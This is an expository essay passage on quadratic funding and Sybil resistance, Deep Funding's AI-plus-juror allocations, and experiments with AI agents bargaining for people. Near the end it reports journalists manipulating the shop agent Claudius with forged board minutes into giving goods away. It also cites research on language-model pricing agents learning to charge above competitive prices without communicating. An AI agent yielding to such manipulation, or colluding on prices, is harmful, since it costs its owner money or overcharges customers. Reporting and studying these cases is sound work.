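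Miller and colleagues designed connection-oriented quadratic funding, which Gitcoin introduced in late 2023. It groups donors by the projects they support. A donor who gives half their money to one project belongs to that project's group with a weight of one half. For each pair of groups, the formula adds to a project's match only if the project has donors in each group who don't belong to the other.

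Suppose two people each give $1 to a project. Applying the published formula gives these results before any scaling:

| The two donors' other donations | Ordinary match | Connection-oriented match |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $0 |
| $1 each to the same second project | $2 | $0 |
| $1 each to two different projects | $2 | $1 |

A hundred fake accounts that support only their owner's project now attract nothing. The owner could disguise them with small donations elsewhere, but a tiny donation gives an account only a tiny weight in another group. An account that gives $10 to the owner's project and 10 cents to another attracts about 1% of the ordinary match. Larger donations elsewhere can still be profitable. If 50 accounts each give $1 to the owner's project and $1 to another project, with no two choosing the same one, their match is $1,225, compared with $2,450 under the ordinary formula.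 The owner gives away $50 to get it, which is still profitable if the pool has enough money to cover the match.

The formula also reduces the match for some people who independently reach the same view of the best projects, and one of the eight round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed objected to this. Gitcoin acknowledged in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* that resisting fake accounts conflicts with letting many small donors outweigh one large one.

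All eight managers still thought the new formula distributed money better. Six had complained, without prompting, that the old one favoured popular projects too much. Half of them worried that the new one gave people less reason to take part, because a donation no longer always brought a match. One of the researchers had worked part-time for Gitcoin, though the managers interviewed had not. Managers also chose the new formula, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction. Those 32 rounds paid out about $4 million of the $4.5 million distributed.

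The effect on allocations was visible in October 2025, when the donation platform Giveth (2025) ran two rounds with Gitcoin. In the larger round, which had a pool of $200,000, the identity service Human Passport had 604 donors and the review site DeVouch had about 29. If all donations had been equal, the ordinary formula would have assigned Human Passport about 450 times as much matching money as DeVouch, but both received $10,000, the maximum per project. The cap explains part of this, but DeVouch could hardly have reached it under the ordinary formula with so few donors. Giveth also looked by hand for fake donors who had passed the identity checks. Removing those it found made no practical difference to the results, though it may not have found them all.

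### The end of Gitcoin's large rounds

Giveth's two rounds had 1,028 and 328 donors. Gitcoin had counted 47,513 donors across its 11 rounds in August 2023, although many of them may have been duplicate accounts.

By October 2025, Gitcoin had sold or closed much of its technology. It sold Passport for $10 million to the Holonym Foundation, which renamed it Human Passport, according to Biometric Update's *Holonym acquires Gitcoin Passport in proof-of-personhood expansion*. In May 2025, Gitcoin closed the division that made its grants software, largely because the division was unprofitable, according to The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division* (2025).

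In early 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed replacing the large rounds with smaller campaigns, each with a specific theme and selected applicants. The stated reason was that a general grants programme risked becoming irrelevant, not that fake accounts had overwhelmed it. By June, Gitcoin was building a consumer product to direct people towards local activities. It planned to keep funding public goods but to move from open-source software towards jobs, mutual aid and physical spaces, according to *Gitcoin DAO* (2026), a budget report by the same author. Gitcoin's experience therefore provides several years of evidence about fake accounts, but none about how its defences would cope with the AI agents of late 2026 in rounds as large as the old ones.

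### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Human Passport accepts several kinds of evidence, because each kind excludes some real people and has its own weaknesses.

| Evidence | What it costs real people | How someone can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | They reveal who they are to the checker, and people without papers can't take part | Forged or stolen documents |
| Biometrics, such as an iris scan | They can't replace an iris if the data leak, and may have to travel to a scanner | Paying people to register and hand over their accounts |
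| Social ties, where members vouch for one another | They reveal whom they know, and newcomers may have nobody to vouch for them | Fake accounts that vouch for one another |
| Staked money, which the owner gets back later | People without savings can't take part | Borrowed money |

World, formerly Worldcoin, verifies people by scanning their irises, while BrightID relies on their social ties. Such systems can limit the loss of privacy by sharing with a website only the fact that somebody has passed the check. The person still has to trust whoever carries out the check.

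AI weakens online document checks most directly, because the checker sees only an image. In February 2024, a journalist at 404 Media passed a crypto exchange's identity check with a picture of a fake document from a website that charged $15 and claimed to generate such pictures with neural networks. A video call is a stronger check, but AI can also generate faces and voices. A supervised iris scanner is harder to fool with software because a person has to stand in front of it.

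A deposit is a weak defence because the attacker gets it back. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* considers requiring 1 ether per account, but notes that this shuts out people who don't have it and that an attacker can borrow it. Borrowing $1,000 for two weeks at 5% annual interest costs about $2, and in the earlier example one extra account could add $100 to the match.

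Even a perfect identity check wouldn't stop people from renting out their accounts or, as in a DAO, letting an agent choose for them. An agent doesn't give its owner extra weight in the formula, since 100 people with agents still count as 100 people. But if many people use the same agent, it may choose the same projects for all of them. Gitcoin's newer formula would then discount their donations as if they came from one group, even though each person had agreed with the choice.

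### More projects than a donor can read

Quadratic funding also requires donors to spend time evaluating projects. One early Gitcoin round had 695 projects and 1,526 donors, according to *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*. At ten minutes per project, a donor would have needed 116 hours to read about them all. The larger Giveth round had only 55 projects, but reading about them would still have taken nine hours. The average donor in that round gave about $29 in total.

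Few people will spend nine hours deciding where to give $29. Round managers told Miller and colleagues that donors mostly chose projects they already knew, so marketing could matter more than good work. In the Giveth round, the average donor made 2.3 donations. A program could read all 55 project descriptions for a few cents, although a description may be a poor guide to whether a project is useful.

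Software can reduce this work for donors. Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up* (2025) describes an autumn 2025 pilot in which people could choose a bundle of 5 to 50 projects to donate to, and an AI agent periodically divided the money among the most active and effective projects in it.

Language models also make applications cheaper to write, which could overwhelm human reviewers. In round 14, Gitcoin paid $3.30 per review and averaged 2.7 reviews per project, for a total of about $9 each. If somebody can generate a plausible application for a few cents, a thousand would cost them tens of dollars to produce and Gitcoin about $9,000 to review. By 2025 Gitcoin was also using AI reviewers, and its *Deep Funding* (2025) records one assessing an application within 49 minutes of its arrival. Fast AI reviews keep the queue short, but applicants may learn to tailor their applications to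 the AI reviewers.

### Deep Funding

In Deep Funding, the project in that application, AI models divide money among many software projects, and people check only a small sample of the models' work. Buterin, who put up the prize money, describes AI as the engine and people as the steering wheel.

The method starts with a map of how projects depend on each other. Ethereum's map had about 40,000 links, too many for a committee to assess. Developers build models that give every project or link a weight, which determines its share of the money. Human jurors then compare a few pairs of projects and judge which is more valuable and by how much. In the original design, the weights from the model that best matched these judgments determined how the whole sum was divided.

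*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors and found 89% agreement when the projects were very different and 63% when they were similar. Thinking for longer did not improve the decisions.

Jurors were worse at estimating how much more valuable one project was than another. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg, who later built an app for jurors, writes that the typical juror called the better project five times as valuable as the other, but the set of weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as the coding tool Remix. Combined with the other answers, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of the money, and the app had given the juror no way to predict that.

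In a trial in late 2025, 30 models competed to predict jurors' comparisons of 45 projects, and the weights the winning model gave the projects determined their shares of the funds. A prediction market on the same judgments ran at the same time. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade in it, five made a profit and three made a small loss, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report by the organisers. The organisers put about $44,000 into the market to make trading possible and got back about $38,000. Some of the traders' profits therefore came from the organisers, who regarded the $6,000 loss as the price of the information.

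The next round, with $350,000 to distribute, used such a market to set the weights. A project with 10% of the weight would receive $35,000. If the market set its originality at 80%, it would keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000 to the projects whose code it uses. Once the jurors' judgments become public, traders whose prices were closer to them make money and the others lose money. Traders gain little from duplicate accounts, because their influence depends on how much money they trade rather than how many accounts they have, and a project that bids up its own weight risks a loss.

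As in a decision market, that protection works only if enough people are willing to trade against a false price. At the time of the status report, traders had staked only $1,500 in a market that would divide $350,000. The winning model from the trial had set the starting weights, and with so little trading it still largely determined the allocation. It had also chosen 80 of the 201 new candidates for the round, before the organisers removed some by hand.

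People were harder to recruit than models. Niemerg's app attracted about 50 logins, and only about 20 jurors completed the process, even after Buterin publicised it. Nearly all the judgments about dependencies came from sessions in which an organiser met or called a project's maintainer. An AI agent sorted through 13,099 possible dependencies for about $10 to $15, which would have taken a person 218 hours at a minute per dependency.

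The app made the jurors' work easier with AI-written summaries, which they praised, and with suggested answers. For dependencies, it filled in all the weights and let maintainers correct them. They typically changed four to seven entries in a list that could have 70. Some corrections used information the model lacked, such as a dependency's role in planned work.

But a suggested answer can also influence the jurors' judgments, which are supposed to test the models. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the contestant Anas describes an entry that treated the app's suggested weights as the best available guide because most jurors would probably change only a few of them. A model can therefore score well by predicting what another model suggested to the jurors. To measure this effect, the organisers could hide the suggestions from a random half of the jurors and compare the two groups' answers.

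A committee of three decides which judgments count when the market pays out. It can reject careless answers and answers from fake jurors, who need only a registered wallet name to take part. But its members each have more influence over the result than any juror. Niemerg proposes requiring each project to supply a juror before it can receive money. These jurors would know the software well, but they would be judging their own projects and their competitors'.

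Niemerg based the app's suggestions on weights from the developer David Gasquez. In notes also titled *Deep Funding*, Gasquez raises the more basic objection that nobody can test whether the final weights are good. A model can predict the jurors accurately even if the jurors are wrong about which software matters.

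## Bargaining through an AI agent

If programs have an advantage because they are fast and monitor constantly, one remedy is to give everyone a program. Personal AI delegates in DAOs apply this idea, and most advertisers already use autobidders. Ordinary purchases are harder to delegate because the agent has to find something its owner wants and then negotiate the price, perhaps with someone else's agent.

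In December 2025, Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, had AI agents bargain on behalf of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised the employees' belongings on the company's chat system and negotiated with one another without asking the employees to approve anything.

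Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Participants learned which one after filling in a survey about all four, and then met to exchange the goods.

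In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Reading every listing for a minute would have taken a person over eight hours, and the median price was only $12, so the agents did work that hardly anyone would have found worthwhile. Faster agents had no advantage, because the software assigned turns at random. Without such a rule, agents that took the first acceptable offer would buy from whichever seller replied first, even if a slower one would have charged less.

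### What a stronger model gained

In the two mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

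These estimates may be slightly too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities. If we ignore this possible bias and add the estimates together, they imply the following prices.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price compared with two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | – |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
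| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

The price is almost the same when both sides have the stronger model as when both have the weaker one, so the advantage in price comes from having a better agent than the other side. A trading firm likewise gains from a faster cable only until its rivals buy one. People could therefore all pay for better agents and still trade at the same prices as before. The extra deals can benefit both sides if the sales would not otherwise have happened, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many of them would otherwise have gone to people with Haiku agents.

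Telling an agent to bargain harder did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who told their agents to negotiate aggressively got about $6 more for their goods, but almost all of this came from the higher prices they had asked for in the interview. Buyers who gave their agents the same instruction didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

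No person bargained for themselves in Project Deal, so it measures the gap between two agents but not the gap between agents and people. Haiku may have negotiated better or worse than many of the people it represented.

### Why people with the weaker model didn't notice

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. An average near 4 can include unfair deals, since a 1 and a 7 also average 4, but participants' satisfaction with their deals also hardly differed between the two models.

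Twenty-eight people had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked everything they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the result from Opus and 11 the result from Haiku. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The sample is too small to show that people were indifferent, but many of them preferred the result from the weaker agent.

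This is less surprising given how little money was involved. The average person took part in between five and six deals in the real market, so at around $2.50 per deal, a weaker model would have cost them about $14 over the week, spread across second-hand goods with no standard price. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) points out that participants could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got.

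In the simulated prediction market that Chen and colleagues ran with Claude models, the stronger model's clearest advantage was 0.67 standard deviations of individual profit. If profits followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the weaker agent would still earn more than one with the stronger agent about a third of the time, so comparing results with a friend would not have helped much in telling whose agent was stronger.

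### What an agent knows about its owner

One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had. It had learned the owner's taste from a short interview, but not that they owned that snowboard.

Anthropic studied this problem more closely in a second experiment, described in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare the agent's estimate of their taste with their own ranking.

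The agents agreed with their owners about which of two books was better in 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so that is about 27 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but an agent that is wrong about 18 pairs will often choose a book its owner likes less.

In Project Swap, the book-trading experiment, misrepresented preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall from the best attainable result. Chen and colleagues report that the 201 participants ended with an average score of 0.55, based on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Misrepresented preferences therefore explain about 0.29 of the 0.34 shortfall, leaving only 0.05 for everything else, including any mistakes in the trading itself.

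The exact share deserves some caution, because the importance of one fault can depend on whether the others have already been corrected. Chen and colleagues found this in their own simulation, where giving the market ideal liquidity raised their overall measure by 0.37 if it was the first improvement, but by nothing if it was the last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. An agent's knowledge of its owner and its skill at trading could interact in the same way, since a good negotiator gains little by getting a bargain on a book its owner doesn't want. Even so, with a split as uneven as 85 to 15, poor knowledge of the owners was probably the larger problem.

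The difficulty doesn't appear in experiments that give agents their preferences directly, as Hoshino and colleagues did when they tested language models in school-choice markets. It is also a reason to qualify the expectation of Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues that agents will make new kinds of market practical by reducing the cost of finding out what people want. A five-minute chat is cheap, and a longer one would presumably teach the agent more. But at $15 an hour, ten more minutes of a person's time costs $2.50, about as much as the better model saved a buyer on one purchase in Project Deal. The extra time makes more sense if the agent can reuse the answers for many purchases.

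### When people and agents bargain together

An agent can also affect people who bargain for themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided privately whether to accept. The game ended after nine turns.

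Each participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI system. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own idea, and a delegate made the move for the player. Players could ignore the help and choose their own move on any turn. The adviser was preferred by 44% of players and the delegate by only 19%, yet only the delegate clearly increased a group's total gains. The AI's proposals were better than people's in all three games, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored them.

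The delegate also helped players who acted by hand, whose gains rose by 21.6% when someone else in the group used it. In the sale of the bike in Project Deal, every extra dollar for the seller was a dollar less for the buyer, but with several colours of chip, a good proposal can help both sides. Suppose a red chip is worth 10 cents to Ana and 50 cents to Ben, while a green one is worth 50 cents to Ana and 10 cents to Ben. If Ana gives Ben three red chips for three green ones, each of them gains $1.20. A program that is good at finding such swaps makes money for its owner by offering other people something they want.

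The game was small and artificial, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the result would carry over to other kinds of bargaining. Every player in a group also had access to the same help, so the game didn't pit people against agents.

People have sometimes beaten an agent by talking to it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how staff goaded Claudius, an AI running a small shop in the company's office, into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss. Claudius did worse in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how nearly 70 journalists dealt with it and twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, once by showing it forged minutes of a board meeting. It gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and finished more than $1,000 in debt.

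Dozens of people were trying to trick a single program for fun, so this is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer would fare, and newer models may be harder to fool. But it shows a risk that a trading script doesn't have. On eBay, ordinary software enforces a bidder's maximum price, so no rival can argue with it. An agent's owner could get the same protection by putting the lowest acceptable price in code that the language model can't change.

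People without an agent may face a different kind of disadvantage. Baronchelli describes a study by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or academic papers, some described by people and others by language models. The assistants favoured the descriptions written by language models, and did so more than human judges. If this also happens in real markets, a seller who writes their own advertisement could lose a sale to one whose agent wrote the advertisement for an equally good product. This would be a structural advantage in the strict sense, because the agent would have won the sale without having any more information about the product or the buyer.

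### Asking the owner first

The simplest protection is for an agent to ask its owner before it agrees to a deal. Anthropic let agents trade without approval in Project Deal, but says this doesn't reflect how it thinks people should use them. Its browser extension for Claude was asking users to confirm purchases in August 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

A confirmation step would have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard, but probably not the sale of the bike for $38, because the price did not look wrong to the people involved. Willison also doubts that ordinary users can judge the security risks of letting an agent act in their browser, which is a reason not to rely on their approval alone.

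Asking for approval also takes up some of the attention that the agent was supposed to save. Five or six confirmations a week are no trouble, but someone whose agent makes a hundred small deals a day will soon approve them without reading them. People may also reject good deals along with bad ones, as they did with the adviser in the trading game. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

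Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window as a compromise. The agent makes the deal, and the owner has a limited time to cancel it. Owners who do nothing keep the benefit of the agent's deal, and an owner whose agent buys a snowboard they already have can send it back. However, the other side can't rely on the deal until the window has closed. Waiting a day is a minor nuisance when the item is a second-hand bike, but in a market where prices move by the second, the owner could cancel whenever the price had moved against them.

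### A minimum standard for agents

A market could also require every agent to meet a standard, by testing each one against the same opponents and admitting only those that got reasonable prices. This would protect people from relying on very poor agents, but not from facing opponents with slightly better ones. If a market had set its standard at the level of Opus 4.5, anyone with a stronger model would still have had an advantage, and the market would have to raise the standard with every new release.

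A market could avoid this by supplying the same model to everyone, as Anthropic did in its all-Opus markets. But people would then have to trust the operator, which might prefer agents that make more deals over agents that get better prices. An advertising platform similarly benefits when its autobidder spends an advertiser's whole budget.

Equal agents can also leave customers worse off as a group. Baronchelli cites research by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents based on language models learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with one another. Small changes to harmless-looking wording in their instructions affected how far prices rose. Testing each agent on its own could miss this, because the high prices arise from how the agents respond to one another. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that tests used to certify agents need to be combined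 with suitable rules, because agents' behaviour depends on the market they are in. They note that Project Swap combined tests with rules on registration, how often agents could act and what happened when a deal failed.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also warn that markets run by agents could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions as a way for agents to divide resources fairly. Skill at haggling would give no advantage in an auction that is strategy-proof for its bidders, but an agent would still need to know how much its owner valued the goods.

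### Showing people what they missed

People in Project Deal couldn't tell that they had a weaker agent. A market's operator could inform them by rerunning each negotiation in simulation with a different model and reporting the difference. Anthropic knew what Haiku cost the seller of the bike only because it had run the same market several times.

A single rerun would be a poor guide, because the price can vary for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic reran each trading session in Project Swap dozens of times and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

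The reports would need careful design, because a company that sells several models could use them to advertise its expensive one by telling customers how much more they would have earned with it. The reports could also reveal private information. If a seller learns that the buyer's agent would have gone up to $65, the seller can start at that price next time. A market could report only averages over many deals, which would hide any one buyer's limit and reduce the effect of luck.

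For common goods, a list of recent prices would provide most of the same benefit at almost no cost. Food banks already use past prices to decide how much to bid for a truckload of cereal. The list is less useful for a lab-grown ruby, which Opus sold for $65 and Haiku for $35, because there may be no recent sale to compare it with.

Sellers can also post a price and refuse to negotiate. Chen and colleagues mention that eBay moved from auctions to posted prices. With a posted price, the buyer's agent only has to find the item and judge whether the buyer would want it at that price. Haggling skill would no longer matter, but the agent would still need the knowledge of the buyer's tastes that was missing in Project Swap.
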